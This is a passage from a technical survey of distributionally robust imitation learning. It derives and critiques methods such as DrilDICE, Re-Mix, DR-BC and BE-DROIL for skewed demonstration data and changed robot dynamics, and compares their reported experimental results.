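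The skewed dataset contains enough information to work this out. Only 1% of its records start in a bend, but one in nine straight-road records has a bend as its next state. Correcting the proportions means giving each bend record a weight of about 9.9 and each straight-road record a weight of about 0.91.

With a deterministic expert, the constraint leaves the adversary hardly any freedom. The adversary can only reweight the records, which contain one action per state, and once the action in every state is fixed, the flow equations have a single solution, $d_E$. If the data include every state that the expert visits and the constraint holds exactly, DrilDICE is therefore BC with the right proportions, and the loss $C_\pi$ has no influence on the weights. In practice, the algorithm enforces the constraint approximately, with a neural network and a limited sample, which gives the adversary some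 freedom.

The correction also relies on the recorded transitions being typical of deployment. It would help a company that records mostly on motorways less than it helps the owner of the faulty recorder. In the company's data, straight road seldom leads to a bend, so the corrected visit frequencies stay at roughly the motorway proportions, unless the state identifies the type of road and $\rho_0$ comes from an unskewed source.

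### From the constraint to weights on records

The full objective combines the flow constraint with a penalty for moving away from the data:

$$\min_\pi\ \max_d\ \mathbb E_{s\sim d}\big[C_\pi(s)\big]-\alpha D_f(d\,\|\,d_D)\quad\text{subject to the flow constraint.}$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ controls how far $d$ can move from $d_D$, as a radius would, with larger values keeping the two closer. Seo and colleagues include the penalty because the algorithm estimates every loss from a finite dataset, and large weights on a few records reduce the effective sample size.

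To solve the inner maximum, they attach a multiplier $\nu(s)$ to each state's flow equation. One can think of $\nu(s)$ as a price for visiting $s$. They then write the unknown distribution as a weight on the data, $w(s,a)=d(s,a)/d_D(s,a)$. Collecting the terms that belong to each record gives

$$\min_\nu\ \max_{w\ge0}\ (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb E_{\rho_0}[\nu(s)]+\mathbb E_{d_D}\big[w(s,a)\,e(s,a)-\alpha f(w(s,a))\big],$$

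$$e(s,a)=C_\pi(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'}[\nu(s')]-\nu(s).$$

The quantity $e$ is the loss in the current state plus the discounted penalty for the next state, minus the penalty for the current state. A record where the policy makes no error can therefore still get a large weight if it leads to a state with a high penalty.

Each weight now appears in a term of its own, so the maximisation splits into one small problem per record. Setting the derivative $e-\alpha f'(w)$ to zero, and replacing any negative answer with zero, gives

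$$w(s,a)=\max\Big(0,\ (f')^{-1}\big(e(s,a)/\alpha\big)\Big).$$

Algorithms that estimate density ratios this way belong to the DICE family, hence the name. For KL divergence, $f(w)=w\log w$ and $f'(w)=\log w+1$, so the weight is $w=\exp(e/\alpha-1)$. This has the same exponential form as the KL weights of ordinary DRO, with $\alpha$ as the temperature and $e$ in place of the loss. No normalising sum is needed, because raising all the Lagrange multipliers by the same amount scales every weight down by the same factor.

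In the recorder example with $\alpha=1$, the weights 9.9 and 0.91 correspond to $e\approx3.29$ in bends and $0.91$ on straight roads. If the policy gets better at bends, $C_\pi$ falls there, and the minimisation adjusts $\nu$ until $e$ returns to these values.

Training alternates between two steps. The first holds the policy fixed, computes its loss on every record and adjusts $\nu$. The second holds the weights fixed and runs weighted BC, minimising $\mathbb E_{d_D}[w\,C_\pi]$. Two shortcuts make the first step practical. Datasets contain few starting states, so in the larger experiments Seo and colleagues average $\nu$ over all recorded states instead of over $\rho_0$. This assumes that trips start from the recorded states in the dataset's proportions, which reintroduces some of the skew. The second shortcut is to use the one recorded next state instead of averaging over $s'$. This causes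 no bias in a deterministic simulator, but it does when the same action in the same state can lead to different next states.

The experiments on simulated bodies use another divergence, which Seo and colleagues call soft total variation. Ordinary total variation has $f(w)=\tfrac12|w-1|$, whose derivative jumps from $-\tfrac12$ to $\tfrac12$ and has no inverse. They replace the jump with a smooth curve, $f'(w)=\tfrac12\tanh(w-1)$, which gives

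$$w=\max\Big(0,\ 1+\tanh^{-1}(2e/\alpha)\Big).$$

These weights are more selective than the KL ones. A record with $e/\alpha=0.4$ gets a weight of 2.1 and one with $e/\alpha=-0.4$ gets 0, whereas the KL weights would be 0.55 and 0.25.

The inverse hyperbolic tangent is defined only when $e/\alpha$ lies between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$. Below this range the right weight is 0. Above it the adversary gains without limit by raising the weight, so an implementation needs a cap, but the published formula and list of implementation details do not give one. The range is also narrow, since even the largest $\alpha$ used for the simulated bodies, 0.1, requires $e$ to stay below 0.05. The choice of cap would matter for training because limiting $2e/\alpha$ to 0.99 limits the weights to about 3.6, while limiting it to 0.999999 allows weights up to about 8.3.

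### How DrilDICE performed

Seo and colleagues compared DrilDICE with BC, unrestricted weighting, the total variation ball and two methods that keep the flow constraint. The first of these two, distribution matching, uses an algorithm called DemoDICE to pick the feasible distribution closest to the data, regardless of the policy's losses. The second, best-case weighting, is based on an algorithm called OptiDICE and reverses the sign of the loss, which gives more weight to states the policy already handles well. Best-case weighting has no rationale as a defence against skew, but Seo and colleagues included it to check whether the DICE framework alone accounted for the gains.

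The first test was Four Rooms, a grid world where an agent walks from a start cell to a goal. The expert spends 8.9% of its time in Room 3, and in one setting Seo and colleagues raised this to 40% in the data. Seven other settings changed the share of another room or of one of the four movement directions. Each dataset had 1,000 transitions plus one for every cell, so no state was missing. The policy was linear and too simple to copy the expert everywhere. For DrilDICE, they used KL weights computed once from a BC policy. They repeated each experiment 50 times.

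When the demonstrations over-sampled Room 3, BC chose correctly in 26 of that room's 27 cells but did poorly elsewhere. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 100, BC averaged 88.5 and DrilDICE averaged 95.0. The difference was much larger in the worst quarter of episodes, where BC scored 55.3 and DrilDICE scored 80.2. DrilDICE had the highest average and the highest worst-quarter score in all eight settings.

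For the harder tests, Seo and colleagues used expert recordings of three simulated bodies: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d, and HalfCheetah. In one group of settings, they split the records by how close the state or action was to a typical one, then made the close group 10%, 50% or 90% of the data. In another, they drew records either evenly across the run or mostly from its beginning, middle or end, as would happen if a recorder failed at certain times.

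| Setting | BC | Unrestricted | TV ball | Matching | Best case | DrilDICE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Four Rooms, Room 3 at 40%, worst quarter | 55.3 | 55.5 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 76.8 | 80.2 |
| Walker2d, 50% close states | 22.9 | 27.8 | 45.1 | 30.2 | 8.1 | 73.7 |
| HalfCheetah, 10% close states | 49.3 | 53.2 | 32.9 | 38.1 | 7.1 | 52.5 |
| Walker2d, mostly mid-trip | 6.7 | 10.6 | 12.5 | 7.4 | 5.5 | 52.6 |
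| Hopper, mostly mid-trip | 27.7 | 27.7 | 23.2 | 38.7 | 14.1 | 25.6 |

DrilDICE had the highest mean in 17 of the 18 rebalanced settings in the paper's table, though the count in the paper's text is 14 of 15. The exception is the HalfCheetah setting above, where unrestricted weighting led by less than one standard error. When the skew depended on time, DrilDICE led in 11 of 12 settings. In the other, Hopper with mid-trip data, it scored slightly below BC and well below distribution matching, although the standard error for distribution matching was 11 points. Some of the wins have little practical value. On HalfCheetah with data from late in the trip, DrilDICE scored 5.7 and BC 2.4, so both essentially failed.

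The ball alone beat BC in 9 of the 18 rebalanced settings and in none of the six on HalfCheetah. The flow constraint may not explain the whole difference, because the comparison also changes the divergence and replaces a radius with a penalty. In half of the Four Rooms settings, the ball's scores equal BC's to the last digit, so it probably had almost no effect there. A supplementary table lists the ball's score on the Walker2d setting above as 8.1 instead of 45.1. This is probably a copying mistake, since 8.1 and its standard error both match the best-case column.

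The choice of divergence made a large difference. With a smoothed $\chi^2$-divergence, DrilDICE scored 30.5 instead of 73.7 on that same Walker2d setting and did worse than BC in four of the six rebalanced HalfCheetah settings. Seo and colleagues suggest that soft total variation helps by concentrating on the records with the largest long-term errors. If the flow constraint held exactly, only one distribution would satisfy it and the divergence would not matter, so the gap comes from the approximations. The choice also hurt the best-case baseline. With the $\chi^2$ version that OptiDICE originally used, best-case weighting beats the main version of DrilDICE in three of the four time-dependent Hopper settings, by 48.4 to 34.7 for late data. Counting those results, DrilDICE leads in 9 of 12 settings.

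In Four Rooms, which comes closer to the exact problem, best-case weighting performed nearly as well as DrilDICE, but distribution matching did not. The first result is consistent with most of the benefit coming from the flow constraint rather than the worst case. The second counts against that explanation, because distribution matching should then have performed nearly as well too.

Correcting skew is probably only part of why DrilDICE helps. DrilDICE scored 81.2 on Walker2d, against 29.0 for BC, even when records were drawn evenly over the trip, which keeps the expert's proportions apart from the discounting. It also needed fewer demonstrations than the other methods when all of them had complete, unskewed trips. Putting more weight on difficult records may simply make better use of a small dataset. Seo and colleagues also found only a weak correlation between a policy's error against the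 expert and its score, so the theoretical bound on that error explains little of the improvement.

### Avoiding the expert's occupancy

Other methods learn a policy by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what the expert is trying to achieve from what it does. Many estimate the expert's occupancy and look for a policy that matches it. On the faulty recorder's data, such a method would aim for a policy that spends 1% of its time in bends. In *ROIL*, Doko, Yang and colleagues (2024) argue that offline datasets are often too small to estimate the occupancy reliably, and they propose a robust method that does not estimate it. Their method is model-based, so it needs a model of how the environment responds to actions, whereas DrilDICE needs only the next state in each record. Such a model is easy to supply for a small grid world but hard for a robot arm with a camera.

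### Proportions between whole datasets

Developers of general-purpose robot policies face a version of the same problem on a larger scale. They pool demonstrations from many laboratories and robots, and must decide how often to sample from each source. There is no single expert occupancy to use as the correct target. The Open X-Embodiment collection has more than 60 datasets with over 2 million trajectories, and the developers of the RT-X models trained on 12 of these datasets with weights based on expert intuition. *Re-Mix* (Hejna, Bhateja and colleagues, 2024) instead uses group DRO, with each dataset as a group, to look for weights that make a policy do well on every source.

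Plain group DRO would favour whichever dataset has the highest loss, and a dataset can have a high loss because its demonstrations are noisy. Re-Mix therefore subtracts the loss of a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, trained beforehand on all the data in proportion to size:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_q\ \sum_i q_i\big[L_i(\pi_\theta)-L_i(\pi_{\text{ref}})\big],$$

where $L_i$ is the BC loss on dataset $i$ and the weights $q_i$ add up to 1. Sima, Xue and Guo (2026), in *ProMix*, illustrate the difference with two datasets. On the first, noise keeps every policy's loss at 0.90 or above, and both policies are at 0.90. On the second, the current policy is at 0.60 and the reference at 0.50. Plain group DRO puts all the weight on the first dataset, where nothing can improve. The excess loss is 0 there and 0.10 on the second, so Re-Mix would put the weight on the second.

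The reference policy thus helps DRO tell difficult data from bad data better than it could from the loss alone. But the excess loss measures only how far the policy trails the reference, so it can miss room for improvement. If the best possible loss on the second dataset were 0.20 but the reference had also stopped at 0.60, the excess would be zero and the dataset would lose its weight.

Robot data need some preparation before losses can be compared across datasets. Hejna and colleagues scale the actions in each dataset to a common mean and variance, then sort them into bins so that the policy predicts categories. They tested the scaling by pairing real demonstrations with a dataset of random actions. When they scaled the real actions only to a fixed range, group DRO gave 94% of the weight to the random data. Matching the mean and variance reduced this to 16%. They also stop training the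 reference model before it overfits any dataset, because the excess loss nearly equals the ordinary loss when the reference loss is near zero.

Each training step raises the weights of datasets with a high excess loss and then updates the policy on the weighted data. At the end, Re-Mix discards this policy, averages the weights over the run and uses the averages to train a new policy in the ordinary way. The worst-case bound of DRO therefore motivates the choice of weights but does not apply to the policy deployed on the robot.

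Hejna and colleagues tested the weights on two real robot arms, with 10 trials per task, after adding a few demonstrations from their own laboratory to every training mixture. On the RT-X data, they report an average improvement of 38% over sampling by dataset size and 32% over the experts' weights. Re-Mix had cut the share of Kuka, a dataset that a robot collected autonomously, from 24.9% to 12.1%, and raised the share of Toto, a small dataset, from 3.4% to 16.3%. Hejna and colleagues attribute Toto's increase to its unusual distribution of actions, which they do not consider a good reason for more weight. Any benefit from the increase may have been partly luck, because Toto contains pouring movements similar to one of the test tasks.

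The other collection, Bridge V2, has 50,000 demonstrations, all from one type of robot arm. Re-Mix made no notable difference there when the policy trained on all the data. Hejna and colleagues suggest that the model could fit every scene well anyway. The weights mattered more when they used them to decide which data to discard. After they cut the RT-X data to a quarter of its size, average success was 82.5% with Re-Mix, 52.5% with the experts' weights and 37.5% with sampling by size. Re-Mix also did better than the alternatives when they made the same cut to Bridge V2. Using a reference policy from 50,000 steps later in training, when it had begun to overfit, lowered success by more than 15%.

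Re-Mix trains on the full data twice before it trains the final policy. Sima and colleagues run the same kind of search with a small model of about 15 million trainable parameters and pass the resulting dataset weights to larger models. They report that their search takes 11 GPU-hours, compared with 16 for a Re-Mix search at 50 million parameters and 192 at 7 billion, not counting the runs they used for tuning. They also add an entropy term with coefficient $\lambda$, which makes the adversary's best weights proportional to $\exp(g_i/\lambda)$, where $g_i$ is the excess loss on dataset $i$. This keeps every dataset's weight above zero. At their setting of $\lambda=0.1$, an excess loss that is higher by 0.1 multiplies the weight by about 2.7.

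They trained 50-million-parameter policies on 9,500 demonstrations from seven sources and tested them on robots:

| Weights | Average success | Worst source |
|---|---:|---:|
| Equal for every source | 68.4% | 51.4% |
| Re-Mix, reimplemented | 74.8% | 65.4% |
| ProMix | 76.2% | 68.5% |
| ProMix without the reference policy | 72.4% | 54.2% |
| ProMix without the entropy term | 73.8% | 48.7% |

The averages for Re-Mix and ProMix are too close to tell apart, as Sima and colleagues acknowledge, so the benefit is a search that takes less compute. The last two rows are more informative about the method. Without the reference policy, most of the gain on the worst source disappears, which supports using excess loss. Without the entropy term, the weights collapse onto one source and the worst source does worse than with equal weights, even though group DRO is meant to help it.

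Sima and colleagues report separate results for five of the seven sources, and success on all five was higher than with equal weights. But the averages over all seven imply that success on the other two, table wiping and handling mugs, fell from about 80% to 75%.

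## Environments that respond differently after training

DrilDICE can restore missing bends because the recorded transitions show how often a straight road leads into one. This works only if the environment still responds to the expert's commands as it did during recording. Two methods, DR-BC and BE-DROIL, use only demonstrations from the original environment to try to prepare a policy for dynamics shift, which could be caused by an icy road or a new steering rack.

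### A worst case over environments

Both methods start from the same game. Let $P_0$ be the dynamics during recording. The adversary may replace them with any $P$ that satisfies

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(P(\cdot\mid s,a),\,P_0(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\le\rho'$$

for every state and action. With $\rho'=0.01$, it can turn one in a hundred outcomes of any steering command into a skid. The expert keeps its old policy $\pi^*$ in the altered environment and visits states there with occupancy $d_P$. The learner solves

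$$\min_\pi\ \max_P\ \mathbb E_{s\sim d_P}\big[\ell(s,\pi)\big],$$

where $\ell$ still measures disagreement with the expert. The adversary sets the disturbance separately for each state and action, so it can make the road slippery only where the learner copies badly. Real ice is less selective, which makes this worst case somewhat pessimistic.

An offline learner cannot sample from $d_P$, because its recordings come from $P_0$. Panaganti, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Behavioral Cloning for Robust Imitation Learning*, introduced DR-BC, which replaces the set of environments with a set of state distributions. Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar (2026), in *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins*, restate the lemma from that paper that permits the replacement:

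$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}(d_P,\,d_{P_0})\le\frac{\gamma\rho'}{1-\gamma}.$$

The expert's occupancy therefore stays within a total variation ball around the recorded occupancy, whichever environment the adversary picks. The ball also contains distributions that no permitted environment would produce, so the worst case over the ball is at least as bad as the worst case over the permitted environments. A policy that performs well across the whole ball therefore also performs well in every permitted environment.

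Training against the ball takes one extra variable. For a radius $\rho$, Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar write the inner maximum as

$$\min_\lambda\Big\{\lambda+\mathbb E_{s\sim d_{P_0}}\big[(\ell(s)-\lambda)_+\big]+\rho\,\big(\max_s\ell(s)-\lambda\big)_+\Big\},$$

where $(x)_+$ means $x$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise, and the maximum runs over recorded states only. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best $\lambda$ is the loss below which a share $\rho$ of the recorded states fall. These are the states from which the adversary takes probability. The policy's gradient then ignores them, counts every state above the threshold once and gives the single worst state an additional weight of $\rho$. A training loop can adjust $\lambda$, take a gradient step on the policy and repeat. With the earlier losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 and a radius of 0.2, the best $\lambda$ is 0.1 and the objective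 is $0.1+0.2+0.16=0.46$, the same value as moving the probability by hand.

Since the maximum covers only recorded states, DR-BC cannot prepare the car for states that occur only on ice.

### How far a small change can carry the expert

BE-DROIL uses a version of the lemma that counts the state, the action and the next state together. Agrawal, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Balance Equation-based Distributionally Robust Offline Imitation Learning*, prove that a per-step shift of at most $\rho'$ moves this occupancy by at most

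$$\frac{\rho'}{1-\gamma}.$$

The proof adds two effects. In any given state, the outcome of the expert's action can differ by up to $\rho'$. The states themselves can also shift by up to $\gamma\rho'/(1-\gamma)$, so the total is at most $\rho'/(1-\gamma)$.

At the usual discount factor of 0.99, a shift of $\rho'=0.01$ gives a bound of 1. Total variation can never exceed 1, so the lemma's bound is uninformative when one outcome in a hundred changes. The version for states alone gives 0.99, which is hardly better. At a radius of 1, DR-BC's objective becomes the largest loss on any recorded state. This is the same objective as with the unrestricted adversary, so it has the same problems on skewed data.

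Part of the trouble is the proof. Suppose that every step adds a chance $\rho'$ of landing in a ditch from which the car never gets out. The discounted share of time in the ditch is

$$\frac{\gamma\rho'}{1-\gamma+\gamma\rho'},$$

or about 0.50 for $\rho'=0.01$. No permitted environment can move the state occupancy further than this. To see why, imagine one car in each environment, both following the expert's policy. One can pair their random outcomes so that, until they first separate, they separate with a chance of at most $\rho'$ at each step. The lemma adds up these chances as if the cars could separate again and again. For $\rho'=0.001$ the error is small, with a bound of 0.099 against a true worst case of 0.090. At 1% the bound is about twice too large, but even the correct value would let the adversary move half of all visits.

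The radii that researchers use in practice correspond to very small shifts. Agrawal and colleagues tested DR-BC with a robustness parameter between 0.2 and 0.6, depending on the robot. If this parameter is the radius of the ball over states and $\gamma=0.99$, the lemma covers changes of only 0.2% to 0.6% in the outcome of each action.

### Reweighting whole transitions

Like Seo and colleagues, Agrawal and colleagues object that DR-BC's ball includes impossible distributions, and they also add a flow constraint. But DrilDICE's version of the constraint contains the transition probabilities $P(s\mid u,b)$, which are unknown under dynamics shift.

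BE-DROIL removes them by working with $d(s,a,s')$, the share of visits in which the expert is in state $s$, takes action $a$ and arrives in $s'$. The constraint becomes

$$\sum_{s'}d(s,a,s')=\pi^*(a\mid s)\Big[(1-\gamma)\rho_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{u,b}d(u,b,s)\Big].$$

The left side counts departures from $s$ by action $a$, and the last sum counts arrivals in $s$ from any state. The formula needs no separate transition model because each triplet already contains its next state. The triplet weights also determine the adversary's environment, where the new probability of reaching $s'$ after taking action $a$ in $s$ is the weight on $(s,a,s')$ divided by the total weight on $(s,a)$.

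Suppose the recordings contain two kinds of state, normal driving and a slight skid. From normal driving, 5% of steps lead into a skid, and the expert always corrects a skid in one step. The adversary raises the 5% to 20%. With trips that start in normal driving and $\gamma=0.99$, this increases skids from 4.7% to 16.5% of visits. The adversary does this by giving a weight of 0.74 to each record that stays in normal driving and 3.5 to each record that enters a skid. The flow constraint then requires a weight of 3.5 on the records that leave a skid too, so training puts more emphasis on correcting skids. A method with one weight per state-action pair could not do this, because it would have to give the same weight to steps that stay on course and steps that begin a skid.

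In this example, the per-step shift is 0.15 and the occupancy moves by about 0.24, well below the lemma's bound of 15. The expert recovers quickly, so the changes do not accumulate.

Each triplet's weight follows from the same formula as in DrilDICE, with a variable $\tau$ in place of the fixed coefficient $\alpha$. Training adjusts $\tau$ to keep the divergence within a chosen radius $\rho$. The quantity $e$ becomes

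$$e(s,a,s')=\ell(s,\pi)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{a'\sim\pi^*}\big[Q(s',a')\big]-Q(s,a).$$

The multiplier $Q$ plays the same role as $\nu$ in DrilDICE. When the expert is deterministic, there is one action per state, so $Q$ and $\nu$ are the same function. The more important difference is how the methods use the recorded next state. DrilDICE uses it only as a shortcut, which introduces bias when the dynamics are random, while the adversary in BE-DROIL uses it to change the dynamics.

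Anyone implementing the method should work from the derivation, because the final objective in the preprint has $-\rho f(w)$ where the preceding steps give $-\tau f(w)$. Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar use $\tau$ in the same objective in their later paper. An appendix table in the preprint lists the KL weight as $e^{e/\tau}-1$, but the formula beside it gives $e^{e/\tau-1}$.

A deterministic recorded environment is a more serious problem, because each state-action pair then has only one next state in the data, and reweighting cannot change where an action leads. If the expert is also deterministic, the flow constraint leaves the adversary no choice, as in DrilDICE, and solving BE-DROIL exactly would be the same as ordinary BC on the expert's occupancy. Agrawal and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots that come very close to this case.

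### Four robots under altered physics

The tests used four bodies in the MuJoCo physics simulator: Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant. The experts were policies trained with TD3, a reinforcement learning algorithm that produces deterministic policies. Agrawal and colleagues trained BC, DR-BC and BE-DROIL on 2,000 to 8,000 expert samples per robot under normal physics. They then altered one physical property at a time and averaged the return over 100 episodes for each setting. They report the results as curves and describe them as follows:

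| Robot | Altered properties | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Gravity, joint damping, thigh stiffness | BC falls over under moderate changes; DR-BC declines steadily; BE-DROIL declines gradually under extreme ones |
| Ant | Hip and ankle stiffness, actuator range | BC collapses; DR-BC declines moderately; BE-DROIL stays nearly constant |
| Walker2d | Gravity, actuator range, foot damping | BC often falls; DR-BC gradually deteriorates; BE-DROIL declines mildly |
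| HalfCheetah | Back stiffness, joint damping, friction | BE-DROIL does best under changed stiffness but declines more steeply under damping and friction |

Agrawal and colleagues attribute BE-DROIL's weak results on HalfCheetah to tuning. DR-BC used a separate radius and learning rate for each robot, while BE-DROIL used one configuration, which they had optimised on Ant. They say that small adjustments to the learning rate and radius closed most of the gap, but give no figures. Using a single configuration makes BE-DROIL's wins on Hopper and Walker2d more convincing, but its win on Ant is weaker evidence because they tuned it there.

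The theory explains these results poorly. In a deterministic simulator, even a slight change in gravity sends the robot to a slightly different position. Total variation depends only on whether the outcomes coincide, so the distance between the old and new dynamics is 1, the maximum, and so none of the gravity tests lies inside an ambiguity set with $\rho'$ below 1. A Wasserstein distance would describe such changes better because it accounts for how far apart the two positions are.

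The gains may come from enforcing the flow constraint only approximately, which gives the adversary more freedom to put weight on records that the policy copies badly. BE-DROIL also treats every recorded state as a possible start, as DrilDICE did. The training setups differed as well. BE-DROIL trained a stochastic policy with ReLU units for one million steps with batches of 512, whereas the other two methods used tanh units, two million steps and batches of 256. The most useful missing baseline is DrilDICE, whose weights are almost identical on these data but which is not claimed to handle changed dynamics. If it did as well as BE-DROIL, the robust derivation would not be the reason for the gains. The 100 episodes do not settle this either, because they measure how much one trained policy varies between episodes, not how much results vary between training runs.

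### When the expert's old action is wrong

Both methods compare a policy with what the expert did in the original environment. A simple model of steering shows what this comparison leaves out. Let $x$ be the car's distance from the middle of the lane. The driver gives a steering command of $-kx$, and the car moves by $b$ times the command, so its next distance is $(1-bk)x$. In the recordings, $b=1$ and the expert uses $k=1$, which brings the car back to the middle in one step.

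Now a workshop fits a steering rack that makes the car respond 2.5 times as strongly to each command. Under the expert's old rule, each step turns $x$ into $-1.5x$, so a car that starts 10 centimetres off the middle is almost 6 metres off after ten steps. A learner that copies the old rule perfectly has zero imitation loss in every state and therefore under every distribution, so the worst-case objective is zero even though the car leaves the road. The right rule for the new rack has $k=0.4$, but DR-BC and BE-DROIL would both penalise it because its commands are 60% smaller than the expert's.

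At best, either method reproduces the old expert, and running that expert in the altered simulator would show how well it performs there. BE-DROIL kept Ant walking with weaker actuators, which suggests that the old actions still worked reasonably well, since the method had no other actions to learn from. Many expert policies correct small disturbances by design and will tolerate some change in physics. Wrong old actions are probably not the main reason BE-DROIL trailed DR-BC on HalfCheetah, because both methods copied the same expert.

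The second assumption is that a low loss on the expert's states means a good return for the learner. The adversary changes where the expert goes, but the learner's return depends on the states it reaches through its own actions. Under a milder change, $b=1.9$, the expert's rule turns $x$ into $-0.9x$, so the car swings from side to side and settles. A learner with $k=1.06$ turns $x$ into $-1.014x$, and its swings grow about fourfold over 100 steps. On the expert's states, its commands are only 6% too large, and the difference shrinks towards zero as the expert settles. The same learner was safe on the original road. Changed dynamics can therefore turn a harmless copying error into one that makes the car unstable, without raising the loss on the expert's states by much. Seo and colleagues had already found only a weak link between copying error and score under unchanged physics.

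ROIL avoids this second assumption by comparing returns. Doko and colleagues look for a policy that minimises

$$\max_{\pi_e}\ \max_r\ \big[J(\pi_e,r)-J(\pi,r)\big],$$

where $J$ is the discounted return, $\pi_e$ ranges over all policies that agree with the demonstrated actions, and the reward $r$ is a weighted sum of known features. The weights' absolute values may add up to at most 1. The worst reward always lies at a corner of this set, where a single feature has a weight of 1 or −1. With $k$ features there are only $2k$ corners to check, and the problem becomes a linear program. Since $J(\pi,r)$ depends on the states that the learner itself visits, a policy that copied well but then drifted into the ditch would score badly. However, ROIL computes these returns with one fixed transition model. Letting the model vary as well would address dynamics shift, but the linear program would no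 longer apply as it stands.

The most direct remedy for the first assumption is to obtain experts who know the new conditions. RIME, from *Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics* by Chae, Han and colleagues (2022), learns from several experts in environments with different sampled dynamics. It minimises a risk based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the learner and each expert. This divergence measures how far each of two distributions lies from their average, and it stays finite even when an expert never takes an action that the learner takes. In the steering model, RIME could learn from one expert with $k=1$ and another with $k=0.4$. A compromise of $k=0.7$ turns $x$ into $0.3x$ with the old rack and $-0.75x$ with the new one, so the car settles in both cases. DR-BC and BE-DROIL could find this compromise only by accident, because their data contain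 only the first expert.

RIME needs experts for several environments and lets the learner practise in them during training, which is easy in a simulator but slow or dangerous with a real car. A compromise between the two experts' rules also has limits. If the car responded ten times as strongly as before, the midpoint would be $k=0.55$, which turns $x$ into $-4.5x$. Adaptive control instead corrects the commands while the machine runs. *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (2025) calls for controllers that handle changed dynamics and the learner's own errors together.

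### Choosing among policies learned beforehand

Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar's paper of May 2026 applies the same two robust objectives to behaviour foundation models. Such a model first trains on a large body of exploratory data without any particular task. It learns two functions, $F$ and $B$, whose product approximates how often a policy that takes action $a$ in state $s$ will later visit each state $s'$:

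$$M^{\pi_z}(s'\mid s,a)\approx F(s,a,z)^\top B(s').$$

The vector $z$ represents a task. For a reward $r$, it is the average of $B(s)\,r(s)$ over the data, and the policy $\pi_z$ picks the action with the highest $F(s,a,z)^\top z$. To imitate an expert, one starts with $z$ as the average of $B$ over the demonstrated states and adjusts it until $\pi_z$ matches the demonstrated actions. The rest of the model stays fixed, so imitation means choosing among the existing policies $\pi_z$.

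The robust versions change only this last step. RBFM-Light chooses $z$ against a total variation ball over states, as DR-BC does, and needs only one additional variable, $\lambda$. RBFM-Heavy uses BE-DROIL's weights on triplets with the flow constraint. Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar tested both on simulated two-legged, four-legged and cheetah-like robots, in 60 combinations of task, altered property and pretraining data. The changes were as large as twice the normal body mass, a 37-degree tilt in gravity, or actuators limited to 30% of their range. Each result is an average over five random seeds, with 100 episodes per seed. In most settings, RBFM-Heavy did best under strong changes, followed by RBFM-Light, and the ordinary model, FB-IL, declined most steeply.

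They also compared the three with DR-BC and BE-DROIL on the two-legged robot as its body mass increased. Under normal and moderately increased mass, even FB-IL clearly outperformed both single-task robust methods. BE-DROIL matched or slightly outperformed FB-IL only under large increases, and both RBFM versions stayed ahead throughout. Pretraining therefore mattered more here than the robust objective, at least until the change became severe. One likely reason is that exploratory data contain many states an expert would never visit, so the family includes policies that can act well in them.

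The comparison also favours the pretrained models because a behaviour foundation model generated the expert demonstrations, so a learner that chooses from such a model's policies may find one very close to the expert. DR-BC and BE-DROIL had to learn each task from only four demonstrated trips. RBFM-Light took 5 minutes and RBFM-Heavy took 10, against 5 to 6 hours for the single-task methods, but these times exclude pretraining. Only developers who need many tasks can spread the pretraining time across them. On the one task where Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar varied the amount of pretraining data, the robust versions had a consistent advantage only with a million recorded transitions. With 100,000, the methods showed no clear order.

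They chose the radius by trying values from 0.2 to 1.0 on a jumping task with softer ground. Small radii gave higher returns on normal ground but a sharp drop on soft ground, while larger ones gave slightly lower returns on normal ground and declined more slowly as it softened. They used 0.8 in all experiments. The jumping task was also one of the tests, so knowledge of the shift again helped to set the radius. The value is also hard to interpret. BE-DROIL measures divergence by soft total variation, which cannot exceed about 0.72. If RBFM-Heavy uses the same measure, a radius of 0.8 excludes nothing, and only the flow constraint limits the adversary.

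## Unreliable demonstrators and observations

DrilDICE, DR-BC and BE-DROIL all treat the expert's recorded actions as correct. A tired driver who cuts corners breaks this assumption, and so can a sensor that misplaces the car in its lane. Putting more weight on high-loss records may then make the policy worse, as it did with the faulty logger.

### A worst case over demonstrators

Bashiri, Ziebart and Zhang (2021), in *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, trust only certain averages of the demonstrations. They describe each state-action pair by a vector of features $\phi(s,a)$, such as speed, lane and distance to the nearest car. Adding these up over a trip, with the usual discount, and averaging over the recorded trips gives a vector $\tilde\mu$. The adversary may play any demonstrator $\check\pi$ that reproduces this vector, and the learner solves

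$$\min_{\hat\pi}\ \max_{\check\pi}\ L(\hat\pi,\check\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E_{\check\pi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\phi(s_t,a_t)\Big]=\tilde\mu,$$

where $L$ measures how differently the two behave. This is DRO in the strict sense, because the adversary picks a distribution from an ambiguity set. Averages define the set, as in Scarf's stock-ordering problem, so it has no radius.

Errors that cancel out across trips barely change $\tilde\mu$ and do little harm, but errors shared by all the trips shift it. For example, if the driver always cuts corners, the average distance from the kerb is wrong, and a careful driver falls outside the set.

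Bashiri and colleagues call their 2021 framework DROIL, but BE-DROIL is a different kind of method. In BE-DROIL, the letters stand for distributionally robust *offline* imitation learning, and the adversary changes the environment. In the 2021 game, the dynamics are fixed and the learner must know them. The 2025 paper on controllers for changed dynamics has the same main title as the 2021 paper but is separate work.

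### Why log loss leads to maximum entropy

An older method, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, picks the most evenly spread (highest-entropy) distribution over trips that matches the average features. Bashiri and colleagues proved that the game has the same solution when $L$ is the log loss.

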